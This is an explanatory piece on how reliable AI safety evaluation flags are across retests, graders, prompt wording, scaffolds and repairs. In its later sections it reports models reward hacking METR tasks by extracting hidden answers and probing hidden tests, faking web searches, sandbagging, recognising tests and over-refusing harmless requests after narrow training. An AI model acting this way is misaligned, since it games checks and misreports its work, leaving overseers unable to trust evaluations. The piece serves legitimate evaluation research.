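This kind of error is still limited, and it is largest when the model is equally likely to refuse or fulfil every request. On SORRY-Bench's 440 requests, the standard deviation would then be 2.4 points, and the highest and lowest of five runs would differ by about 5.5 points on average. But a developer who measures random error on a model and then fine-tunes that model should measure the error again, because the old figure may be too small for judging whether a change in the score is real.

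### One failure in a hundred attempts

Repeated testing can show how often a model fails a prompt per attempt, or whether it fails at least once in a given number of attempts. If the model fails only sometimes, more attempts make the estimate of its failure rate more precise without changing the rate itself, but they increase the chance of at least one failure.

This distinction matters for judging accelerated prompt stress testing, a method named after engineering tests that expose electronics to heat or vibration so that faults appear sooner. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, applied it to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The study used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 categories, from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark organised by the kinds of risk that regulations and company policies mention.

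A shallow test used three responses per prompt at temperature 0. A deep test then used 100 per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, counted a response as a failure if it was harmful or incoherent, or if it did not clearly refuse a harmful request.

Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can hide large differences between models. GPT-OSS scored 0.989 out of 1 on the shallow test and Gemma scored 0.978, but on the deep test at temperature 0, GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma failed 19.5%. Gemma did worse on both tests, and it also failed more often when only harmful responses counted as failures (5.4%, against 1.3% for GPT-OSS).

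The extra responses cannot explain why the gap looks so much wider on the deep test, because an average over three responses has the same expected value as an average over 100. The shallow test gave half a point to a response that avoided the request without clearly refusing it, while the deep test counted that response as a complete failure. But applying the shallow rule to the deep test's labels gives about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma, well below their shallow scores. Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance, so something else about the scoring probably changed between the two tests.

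A companion paper on the same four models, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), makes the stronger claim that deeper sampling causes "systematic re-ranking" of models, but it gives no table of ranks before and after. It also puts the number of prompts at about 225, not 90. With only three responses per prompt, one model already stood out, failing 31.9% of the time while the other three failed roughly 7% to 11% of the time, so a tester looking for outliers would have flagged it.

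The same paper states that failure probabilities rise with the number of samples before they level off. The share of prompts with at least one failure does rise with more samples, but the failure rate per attempt should not rise consistently. The first paper reports that, for every model, fewer prompts were free of failures on the deep test than on the shallow one. Taking more samples per prompt would be enough to produce that result, provided some prompts fail only occasionally.

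Deeper sampling can still change a ranking if the ranking uses that share. Suppose model X always fails 10% of the prompts and never fails the others, while model Y fails every prompt 5% of the time. Model X has the higher failure rate per attempt, however many attempts the tester makes. But the share of prompts with at least one failure changes:

| Attempts per prompt | Model X: prompts with at least one failure | Model Y: prompts with at least one failure |
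|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 10% | 14% |
| 20 | 10% | 64% |
| 100 | 10% | 99% |

Model Y is safer if each user asks once, but more dangerous if an attacker can keep asking until it complies. Larsen gave small models each prompt 20 times. For 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, at least one response complied fully. Among those, a user would need a median of two attempts to get a harmful answer.

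If the flag depends on at least one failure, a retest needs the same number of attempts as the first test. A developer who tries each prompt three times in the first round and ten times in the second could see an unchanged model's score get much worse. Using fewer attempts in the retest could make a real problem seem to disappear.

The temperature should stay the same too, because its effect differs between models. In a separate calibration test, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main comparison, GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

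### Grading the same response again

Verdicts can change even when a tester sends the same saved responses back to the same grader. A language model used as a grader generates its verdict token by token, so at a temperature above 0 it may give a different verdict each time. *Reliability without Validity*, a 2026 study of grader models, summarises earlier retests in which graders gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

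Some testers may not know which temperature their grader uses. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, open-source evaluation software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software did not set a temperature or random seed for its grader, so the grader ran at the hosting company's default temperature of 1. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on some borderline responses disagreed up to about 50% of the time, the rate expected from coin tosses.

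Setting the grader's temperature to 0 reduced changes in verdict but did not eliminate them. Tamba made 690 calls to graders from two providers, and one or two of seven borderline items still changed verdict even when the settings forced the grader to choose the most probable token. Testers can no longer set the temperature to 0 when they use Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 as the grader.

A grader can change its verdict at temperature 0 because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, because each sum would be rounded down. Adding the two 0.4s first and then adding 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model does a huge number of additions, keeping more digits but rounding in the same way. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) explains that the way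 requests are batched, which also affects the models under test, can change which low-level code the server runs. If "safe" and "unsafe" have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order.

Tamba's items were borderline cases, where reversals are most likely, so the result does not show how much a model's overall score would change. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured both kinds of change on a larger set. They gave 11 graders 2,303 pairs of responses to safety-related prompts and asked which response in each pair was safer. When the graders judged the same pairs again at temperature 0, between 0% and 5.7% of the verdicts changed.

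| Grader | Verdicts that changed | Change in models' win rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.7% | 0.5 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.2% | 0.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 3.1% | 0.6 points |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.6% | 0.0 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader prefers a model's response. Win rates changed by no more than 0.6 points for any of the 11 graders. For GPT-4 Turbo, about 130 of 2,303 verdicts (5.7%) changed. If they changed in random directions, the net shift would typically be about 11 verdicts, or 0.5 points, which is roughly the shift observed.

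Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant add that a changed verdict is not always a mistake, since two responses may be about equally safe. But they warn that the gaps between models on public leaderboards are sometimes smaller than the changes they measured. They recommend averaging repeated runs for the less consistent graders. All 11 graders are now old models, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

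*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) also found that rankings were steadier than individual scores when grading sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A grader scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a single response's scores rose from an average of 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the responses' average scores had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with their intended levels of sycophancy at every temperature. This was an easy test of ranking, because the responses came from only three widely separated levels and each average used five scores. The same grader might still confuse two models that differ only slightly.

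For most tests with hundreds of items, random grading error at temperature 0 is probably too small to explain a large outlier. It could change the result for a model just above a threshold, or for a test with only a few dozen items. A single-act flag is even more vulnerable to this error, because it may depend on how the grader judged one response.

### The gap between models decides whether a flag lasts

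How much a run-to-run error of one point matters depends on how widely the models' true failure rates vary. If the true rates in a group of models have a standard deviation of 5 points, reliability is 25 / (25 + 1), or about 0.96. If their standard deviation is only half a point, reliability is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.20, and most of the ranking is luck. Reliability can differ this much even if the models in both groups change their answers on the same share of prompts.

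Of Larsen's four models, Qwen 3 refused most often, at 92.5%, over 11 points more than any other. A tester who flagged it as unusually cautious would almost certainly flag it again on an exact repeat. Gemma had the lowest refusal rate, but Llama's was only 0.6 points higher. If that gap is accurate, Llama would refuse less often than Gemma in up to about 30% of single reruns at temperature 1.

The refusal rates and error limits in the first table give a reliability of about 0.98 for all four models, but only about 0.75 without Qwen 3. Both estimates are imprecise because they come from so few models, but they show that one model with a refusal rate far from the others' can make a test look much more reliable than it is for the rest.

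*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on more capable models. It tested nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta in mental-health conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 30 simulated users, each combining a vulnerability such as psychosis or depression with an aim such as seeking approval for a risky plan. Each simulated user talked to each chatbot three times, for up to ten exchanges each time, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the resulting 810 conversations.

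Weilnhammer and colleagues reported an intraclass correlation (the share of the variation in scores that repeats) of 0.75 for one conversation and 0.9 for the average of three. They calculated it across the 270 combinations of chatbot and user profile. Part of the variation that repeats comes from the user profiles, because the chatbots behaved worse with some than with others. The correlation therefore does not directly show whether a chatbot would keep its place in a ranking.

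In the same study, the variance between the chatbots' average scores for overall concerning behaviour was 102.4 times what random differences between repeats would produce. This implies a reliability of 1 − 1/102.4, or about 0.99, for averages over all 90 conversations per chatbot. For one round of 30 conversations, the random variance is three times as large, so reliability is about 0.97.

Under the normal-distribution assumption used for the 20-model example, about 77% of models flagged at two standard deviations would be flagged again at that reliability. This assumption is rough for nine chatbots, and the gaps between individual chatbots would matter more than a general percentage. Grok 4 had the highest scores for concerning behaviour and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest. Still, this test separates its models much better than the invented test, where 26% of flagged models would be flagged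 again.

The estimate of 0.97 applies only to this group of chatbots and these 30 profiles. The group includes older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and newer versions generally scored better than older ones from the same company. Scores might be closer together if only the newest models were compared, and the same random error would then give a lower reliability. All three repeats also used the same grader, so the estimate includes any systematic error in the grader's scores.

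## Does a flag survive a different grader, wording or test setup?

An exact repeat of a test also repeats its systematic errors, so a false flag can survive it. When the error comes from the grader, its size depends on the model's true failure rate p, the share s of real failures that the grader catches, and the share f of harmless responses that it wrongly marks as failures:

expected measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

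Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 4% of prompts. Its grader catches all of them but also marks 8% of the model's harmless responses as harmful. The expected measured rate is 0.04 + 0.08 × 0.96, or 11.7%. With a threshold of 10%, a test of 200 prompts will flag this model about 80% of the time, while the same test with a perfect grader would flag it less than once in a thousand runs. With 2,000 prompts, the false flag will appear about 99% of the time, because extra prompts reduce random error but not the grader's error.

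A tester who knows s and f can reverse the formula:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

But s and f can differ between models, so the tester has to measure them on the flagged model's own responses. If a grader marks harmful and harmless responses as failures equally often (s = f), the measured rate will be the same whatever the true rate is.

### Replacing the grader

The simplest way to look for this error is to regrade the saved responses with a different grader. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Scanners Lie* for Garak, an open-source program that sends a model many prompts designed to make it misbehave and reports how many succeed. About 82% of Garak's own graders are fixed rules, such as a search for typical refusal phrases. Such a rule can count a refusal as a successful attack if the model words it unexpectedly.

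Erez and colleagues ran 25 of Garak's attack categories three times on each of three models (Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and GPT-5-mini) at temperature 0. They then had Grok 4.1 grade the same responses, about 23,000 of them. The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories.

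To estimate which grader was right, the researchers used GPT-5.2 as a reference. In the 22 categories with high disagreement, Garak's graders matched the reference 72% of the time and Grok 89%. For requests to write malicious software, the figures were 21% and 95%. But Garak's graders did better than Grok in four categories, so switching to the newer grader everywhere would have introduced some new errors. The reference is itself a language model, but one of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with it on 93%.

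Erez and colleagues warn in their summary that reported success rates can vary by up to 33 points in either direction depending on the grader. That is closer to a worst case than a typical shift, because they based the range on the share of verdicts where Grok and the reference disagreed, and disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel in the overall success rate.

They also found that the width of this range depended mainly on the attack category and very little on the model. If a grader adds a similar number of false failures to every model's score, some models may cross a fixed threshold, but their ranking will change little. An outlier flag is at greater risk when a grader misreads one model's responses more often than the others'.

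### Mistakes that graders share

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from the machine-learning conference ICML, found errors that did vary between models. The researchers tried to get four open models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, to answer 100 harmful requests. They used five methods, from asking directly to adding strings of text that a program had optimised to defeat the model's refusals. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses that a grader called StrongREJECT had classed as harmful.

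The people judged only 1,437 of those responses, or 22%, to be harmful, even though they counted partial compliance as harmful whether or not the instructions would work. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.)

Four other graders then judged a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many of the graders' results were close to that. On responses to direct requests, one grader was right about 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the cutoff score between safe and unsafe did not solve the problem, because the graders often scored harmless responses as high as harmful ones.

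A model's style can mislead a grader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's finding that adding an apology to the start of a response shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. A model that apologises more than other models could look safer in every round without being safer.

Adding graders helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Two graders that each wrongly mark 8% of harmless responses as harmful will both be wrong on about 0.6% of them if their errors are unrelated, but on the full 8% if they make the same mistakes. The graders in the study shared many mistakes. On responses that the other three graders all got wrong, one grader's accuracy fell from 59% to 30%, and another's from 54% to 17%. For some requests, the graders agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong according to the human labels.

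These results look much worse than the 89% that Erez and colleagues measured, partly because the two studies graded different responses. Erez and colleagues included plain refusals, which are easy to classify. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested older, specialised graders and used only responses that one grader had already marked as harmful, chosen so that half were actually harmless. Its figures therefore don't describe a grader's accuracy over a whole test. But a flagged model's apparent failures are also responses that a grader has marked as harmful, so the study is a good guide to how unreliable the evidence behind a flag can be.

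False alarms also accumulate when a tester counts a prompt as failed after a single bad response. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless responses to the same request. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison of attacks, it had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. A developer who retests with more attempts per prompt may therefore confirm a false flag.

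### Rewording the questions

A model's answer may depend on a detail of the prompt that should not matter. In a gambling test by Mikaelson and colleagues, Claude Opus 5's answers varied more between versions of a prompt than between repeats of the same version. The researchers reversed the order of the options and changed the answer format. They also wrote 37 versions that reworded the same information and 31 that added a sentence, such as a warning that a financial adviser would review the choice.

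The table gives the standard deviation of each model's switching point over repeats and the largest gap between versions, both in tokens of the game's currency. Larger numbers mean a less stable switching point. The last column excludes the most variable fifth of the rewordings.

| Model | Repeats of one prompt | Order of the options | Form of the answer | Rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 0.431 | 0.860 |
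| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0.185 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |

The largest gap between versions tends to grow with the number of versions, even if the wording has no effect. If each measurement of Opus 5's switching point has a standard deviation of 0.312, two measurements will differ by about 0.35 on average. Swapping the options changed the switching point by 0.950, which is well above that. But chance alone would produce a largest gap of about 0.8 among the rewordings, so the observed 0.860 may be mostly noise. If 0.312 is instead the standard deviation of single runs, which the researchers then pooled in groups of 50, chance explains much less of either gap.

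The other three models barely changed. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are stable because they increasingly calculate each option's expected value and choose the higher one. That explanation may not apply to safety tests, which often have no expected value to calculate. The researchers also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model acts as an agent.

### Changing the answer format or the scaffold

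The form of the answer made a much larger difference in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a preregistered study of established safety benchmarks with 62,808 observations from six models in four set-ups. Part of the study gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The first three rows of the table show the share of safe answers. The last two show the share of correct answers on knowledge tests, which served as controls.

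| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| BBQ (social bias) | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 points |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

On BBQ, the gap between the best and worst of five models shrank from 8.4 points to less than 2.5 when the questions changed from multiple-choice to open-ended. A model flagged as an outlier on the multiple-choice version could lose the flag on the open-ended one, where nearly every answer counts as safe.

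The author argues that lenient grading of open-ended answers cannot explain the difference, because scores on the two controls did not rise. The controls make general leniency unlikely, but a grader that is strict about facts could still miss subtle bias, so the controls don't show which version of BBQ measures bias more accurately.

The study also compared scaffolds, the parts of a harness that divide up a task or make a model check its work. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into pieces, sends each piece to the model separately and combines the results. With direct questions, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided sycophancy 49.0% of the time and Llama 4 did so 11.0% of the time. With map-reduce, they did so 32.2% and 29.8% of the time. The gap fell from 38 points to 2.4, although neither model had changed. The average over all six models moved by only two or three points, so this shift would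 not have been visible in it.

Much of map-reduce's overall effect on the benchmarks also came from answer format. The scaffold usually dropped the list of possible answers when it split up a question, and a version that kept the list recovered 40% to 89% of the lost safety score. Scaffold instructions telling models to look for bias worsened their BBQ scores, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 points for a Mistral model.

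A flag on one benchmark may not predict a flag on another. In one study, the rankings of six models reversed between benchmarks, and the author estimated the reliability of an overall safety score at zero. With so few models and benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.75, so the data neither support a single safety ranking nor rule one out.

Small software errors can have effects as large as these. A mistake in the program that read the multiple-choice answers produced a false gap of 48 points on one benchmark, and the scores looked plausible until the author read the responses. The author also describes a joint exercise in late 2024 in which government bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used the same prompting method but got different results, which they traced to how their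 programs extracted the answers and how many tokens the model could use. GSM8K is not a safety test, and its answers are numbers that anyone can check, so tests that require a judgement about harm probably leave more room for disagreement.

### New tasks and new software

Retests of capability have similar problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it is expected to complete in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this length as the time a human expert would need. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

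In January, METR (2026) published new estimates for models it had already measured, after expanding its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moving to different testing software. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The 95% confidence intervals were wide (68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5's first estimate), and METR attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise. (METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, so these are not its current values.)

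An alert threshold of three hours would have flagged GPT-5 on the new tasks but not on the old ones. Yet the seven models for which METR lists both estimates ranked in the same order on both sets of tasks, from Claude Opus 4.5 at the top to the earliest GPT-4 at the bottom. Their capabilities were far enough apart that the changes in their estimates did not reorder them.

METR also tested the effect of the software by running five models on the old tasks with both the old and new versions. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software. For o3, the time horizon was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. On the new tasks the difference nearly disappeared, with o3 at 116 and 119 minutes, so a software effect measured on one set of tasks may not apply to another.

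A retest can also miss a dangerous capability because it gives the model too few tokens. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models tried to break into simulated computer networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the higher limit. If the first test used 100 million tokens and the retest used 10 million, the model could lose its flag without becoming less capable.

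### Different scores from the same runs

A score can depend on what the tester accepts as a success, even when the model, tasks and harness stay the same. An agent reward hacks when it gets credit through a shortcut the tester did not intend, such as finding the answer key. METR runs each task six times and searches the results for signs of reward hacking, using language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs before METR settles the scores.

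According to OpenAI, this review cut GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. The model's behaviour was the same in both calculations. Repeating the test with the original scoring would probably have given another estimate near 13 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to score. It cheated more often than any public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same type of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate work designed to reveal the hidden tests that would decide its score. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

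| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting an attempt as a failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. Any alert threshold between 12 and 70 hours would flag the model under the second and third treatments but not the first.

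The cheating could also justify a separate flag for bad behaviour, which does not depend on the choice of treatment. But that flag may depend on the harness, because METR thinks the prompts and exact task wording can influence how often a model cheats.

### Tests that a model recognises

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass every repeat of that test, so evaluation awareness can cause a systematic error that makes a model look safe. Changing the grader or rewording the questions may not reveal the problem, because the model may still recognise the test.

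Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. Apollo told the model that high scores could lead developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still answered every question correctly on the main test. But in 52% of samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised this as a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with 0% in comparison versions of the test. The correct answers are reassuring, but the model might behave differently if it believed the consequences were real.

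Awareness of being evaluated does not always come with better behaviour. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked for metagaming in OpenAI's o3 at different stages of training. They use the term for reasoning about how someone might grade, reward or monitor the model. In a sandbagging test, metagaming rose from 23.5% of samples late in one stage of training to 54.5% in the released model, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

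In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming instead fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well or had learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the test. Fewer written signs of awareness in a retest are therefore only weak evidence that the model is less aware that it is being tested.

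### Comparing a test with real use

A developer can avoid many of the clues that a model is being tested by using real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with models in the GPT-5 series. The researchers took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next response. A grader counted how many responses showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the resulting rates to forecast how often the new model would show each kind after release.

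The simulated conversations were much harder to tell from real ones than standard tests were. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of those from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Without being prompted, it mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from standard alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. On three measures of awareness, the simulation's rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

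In the best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's standard test. Both figures cover only kinds of banned content that the standard test also measures, and only cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Only four categories met those conditions for GPT-5.4, so the percentages are based on few predictions. When Williams and colleagues included the other kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

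The standard test consists of prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. A model that does badly on them may do worse than its predecessor in situations that users rarely create. Selecting prompts this way also makes regression to the mean likely, because the earlier model will have misbehaved on some of them by chance.

The simulation was less impressive at predicting the actual rates. Williams and colleagues compared it with a forecast that assumed GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better on average. It did better in the categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the forecast in 8 of 11. These categories would matter most to a developer who wants to know whether a flag signals a real change in a model.

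The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own release. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from the simulated environment, not from a change in what users asked. If the environment had matched real use perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

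Agreement between the forecast and real use does not show that either rate is correct, because the same graders measured both. The method also misses rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

Failure rates in real use also change over time. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's release than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also updated its instructions to the models during those periods. A model could therefore have different failure rates in March and May without any change to the model itself.

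### What each change can rule out

If a flag survives a retest, some explanations for it become less likely. Which ones depends on what the tester changed.

| What the tester changes | Explanation that becomes less likely if the flag survives | What could still cause a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the responses | Chance in how the model responded | Any fault in the prompts, harness or grader |
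| The grader, on saved responses | A mistake that only the first grader makes | A mistake that both graders share, or an unlucky set of responses |
| The wording or order of the options | A reaction to one phrasing | A format or topic that misrepresents real use |
| The answer format | An effect of offering a list of answers, or of leaving it out | A grader that misreads the model in both formats |
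| The harness or token limit | A fault in one set-up | A fault in the tasks or the scoring rule |
| The scoring rule, on saved runs | Dependence on one definition of success | Tasks that do not measure the intended ability |
| Invented prompts to real conversations | Behaviour that appears only in artificial tests | The same grader's mistakes, or tools that work differently in real use |

A flag that disappears under a different grader or format is harder to interpret, because the disagreement does not show which result is right. On BBQ, the multiple-choice version may exaggerate bias, or the open-ended version may conceal it. To find out, someone has to read the responses or compare both results with real use.

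A tester can change the grader, wording and harness together in one retest. If the flag persists, it is less likely that any of the three produced it. If the flag disappears, the tester has to restore the original parts one at a time to learn which of them did.

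## Did the fix work, or would the score have fallen anyway?

Developers usually change a flagged model before retesting it, by training it further or by adding instructions and filters around it. If the failure rate then falls, the repair may have worked, but there are three other possible causes. The first failure rate may have been high by chance, so the second moved back towards the average. The training may have taught the model to pass that test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Or the test conditions may have changed, for example because a company updated the grader or put a new filter in front of the model it serves to customers.

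In the 20-model example, a model that first scored 10% should score about 8.1% on a retest even without retraining, so a fall to 8% after retraining is no evidence that the training worked. An unchanged model would score between about 4.3% and 12.0% on 95% of retests, and 5% or lower on about one in 18, so even a halved failure rate is fairly weak evidence that the training helped.

The table shows how to tell the four causes apart by retesting the old checkpoint alongside the new one. Each row covers the case where only one cause is present.

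| Cause of the better score | Does the old checkpoint also improve when retested? | Does the new checkpoint beat the old one on fresh items of the same kind? | Does it beat the old one on a different test of the same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | Yes | No | No |
| A change in the test or the software around the model | Yes, under the same new conditions | No | No |
| Training that fits the test | No | Sometimes | No |
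| A real repair | No | Yes | Yes |

Whether the model does better on fresh prompts depends on what it learned. Memorising answers to particular prompts won't help it on fresh ones, but learning to respond safely to the test's format may help it on any prompt written that way.

### Running the old and new versions side by side

To measure the effect of the fix, the tester runs the checkpoints before and after it on the same fresh items, with the same harness, settings and grader. The tester then subtracts one failure rate from the other, leaving out the score that originally got the model flagged.

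Suppose a repair lowers the flagged model's true rate from 8.1% to 6.1%. A developer who compares the new checkpoint with the old checkpoint's first score of 10% will see an average improvement of 3.9 points, nearly twice the real one. If the developer instead retests the old checkpoint on fresh items, it will average 8.1%, and the measured improvement will average the correct 2 points.

The difference has an error of its own. Prompts on which both checkpoints pass, or both fail, do not affect it. If the old checkpoint alone fails b of the n prompts, and the new one alone fails c:

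difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose the old checkpoint fails 16 of 200 fresh prompts and the new one fails 10, with 8 prompts failed only by the old checkpoint (b = 8) and 2 only by the new one (c = 2). The improvement is 3 points, with a standard error of 1.6. If the checkpoints were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen 11% of the time, so the developer can't yet rule out chance. With 1,000 prompts and the same proportions, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, and chance would almost never produce a 3-point difference.

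A clear difference shows that this checkpoint is better, but not that the training method works reliably. Fraser and colleagues got noticeably different safety scores when they repeated the same training with different random seeds. A developer who wants to reuse the method should train several times and compare each resulting model with the original.

The side-by-side design also can't remove a grader's error if the repair changes that error, for example by making the model apologise more often.

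### What a group of unflagged models adds

If the old checkpoint is no longer available, the tester can instead retest models that nobody flagged or repaired. In the 20-model example, regression would raise their average by only about 0.1 point, so any larger shift suggests that the test has changed.

Suppose the repaired model's score falls from 10% to 6% while the average of the other 19 falls from 5% to 4%. If the change in the test affected every model equally, it accounts for 1 point of the 4-point fall. Regression to the mean accounts for another 1.9, which leaves 1.1 points that the repair might explain. That remainder has a standard error of about 2 points, so the results do not show that the repair had any effect.

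A developer who subtracted only the change in the unflagged models' scores would credit the repair with 3 points. This subtraction does not correct for regression to the mean, because those models' first scores were not unusually high. Models that scored just below the flagging threshold make a better comparison group. One that first scored 9% should fall to about 7.5% without any repair, nearly as large a drop as the flagged model's.

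### Repairs that fit the test

Training against one test can lower the failure rate on that test and almost nowhere else. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) showed this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents proposed ways to train a small open model, ran the training, saw the score and tried again.

One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The team received scores from a single benchmark, on which its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

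Three larger teams, each using a different benchmark, then worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. The median agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its team's benchmark. Each team's winning method changed scores on refusal benchmarks the team had not used by at most 0.03 on average, on a 0-to-1 scale.

The researchers had kept the test prompts hidden from the agents, so fresh prompts from the same benchmark would probably not have exposed the problem. It appeared only when the agents were tested on a different benchmark.

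Some methods lowered the failure rate by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a check on whether the model still answers harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while methods that passed closed 28.6%. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. A comparison of old and new checkpoints should therefore include harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

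### Choosing a checkpoint because it passed

If a developer picks a checkpoint because it scored well, regression to the mean will tend to make it score worse on the next test. A critic raised a related problem with the alignment assessment in Claude Opus 4's system card, the report Anthropic published with the model.

Developers can run the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training, use the results to adjust the training, and stop when enough tests pass. The released snapshot will then pass because training continued until one did. It may be well behaved in general, but it may also behave well only in the tested situations, or recognise the tests and hide its intentions. It could also be as bad as the earlier snapshots and have passed by chance.

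The lucky snapshot is easy to calculate. Suppose every snapshot has a true failure rate of 8%. The developer gives each one 200 fresh prompts and releases the first that fails no more than 10 of them, or 5%. Each snapshot has a 6.9% chance of passing by luck, so with 20 snapshots:

P(at least one passes) = 1 − (1 − 0.069)²⁰ ≈ 76%

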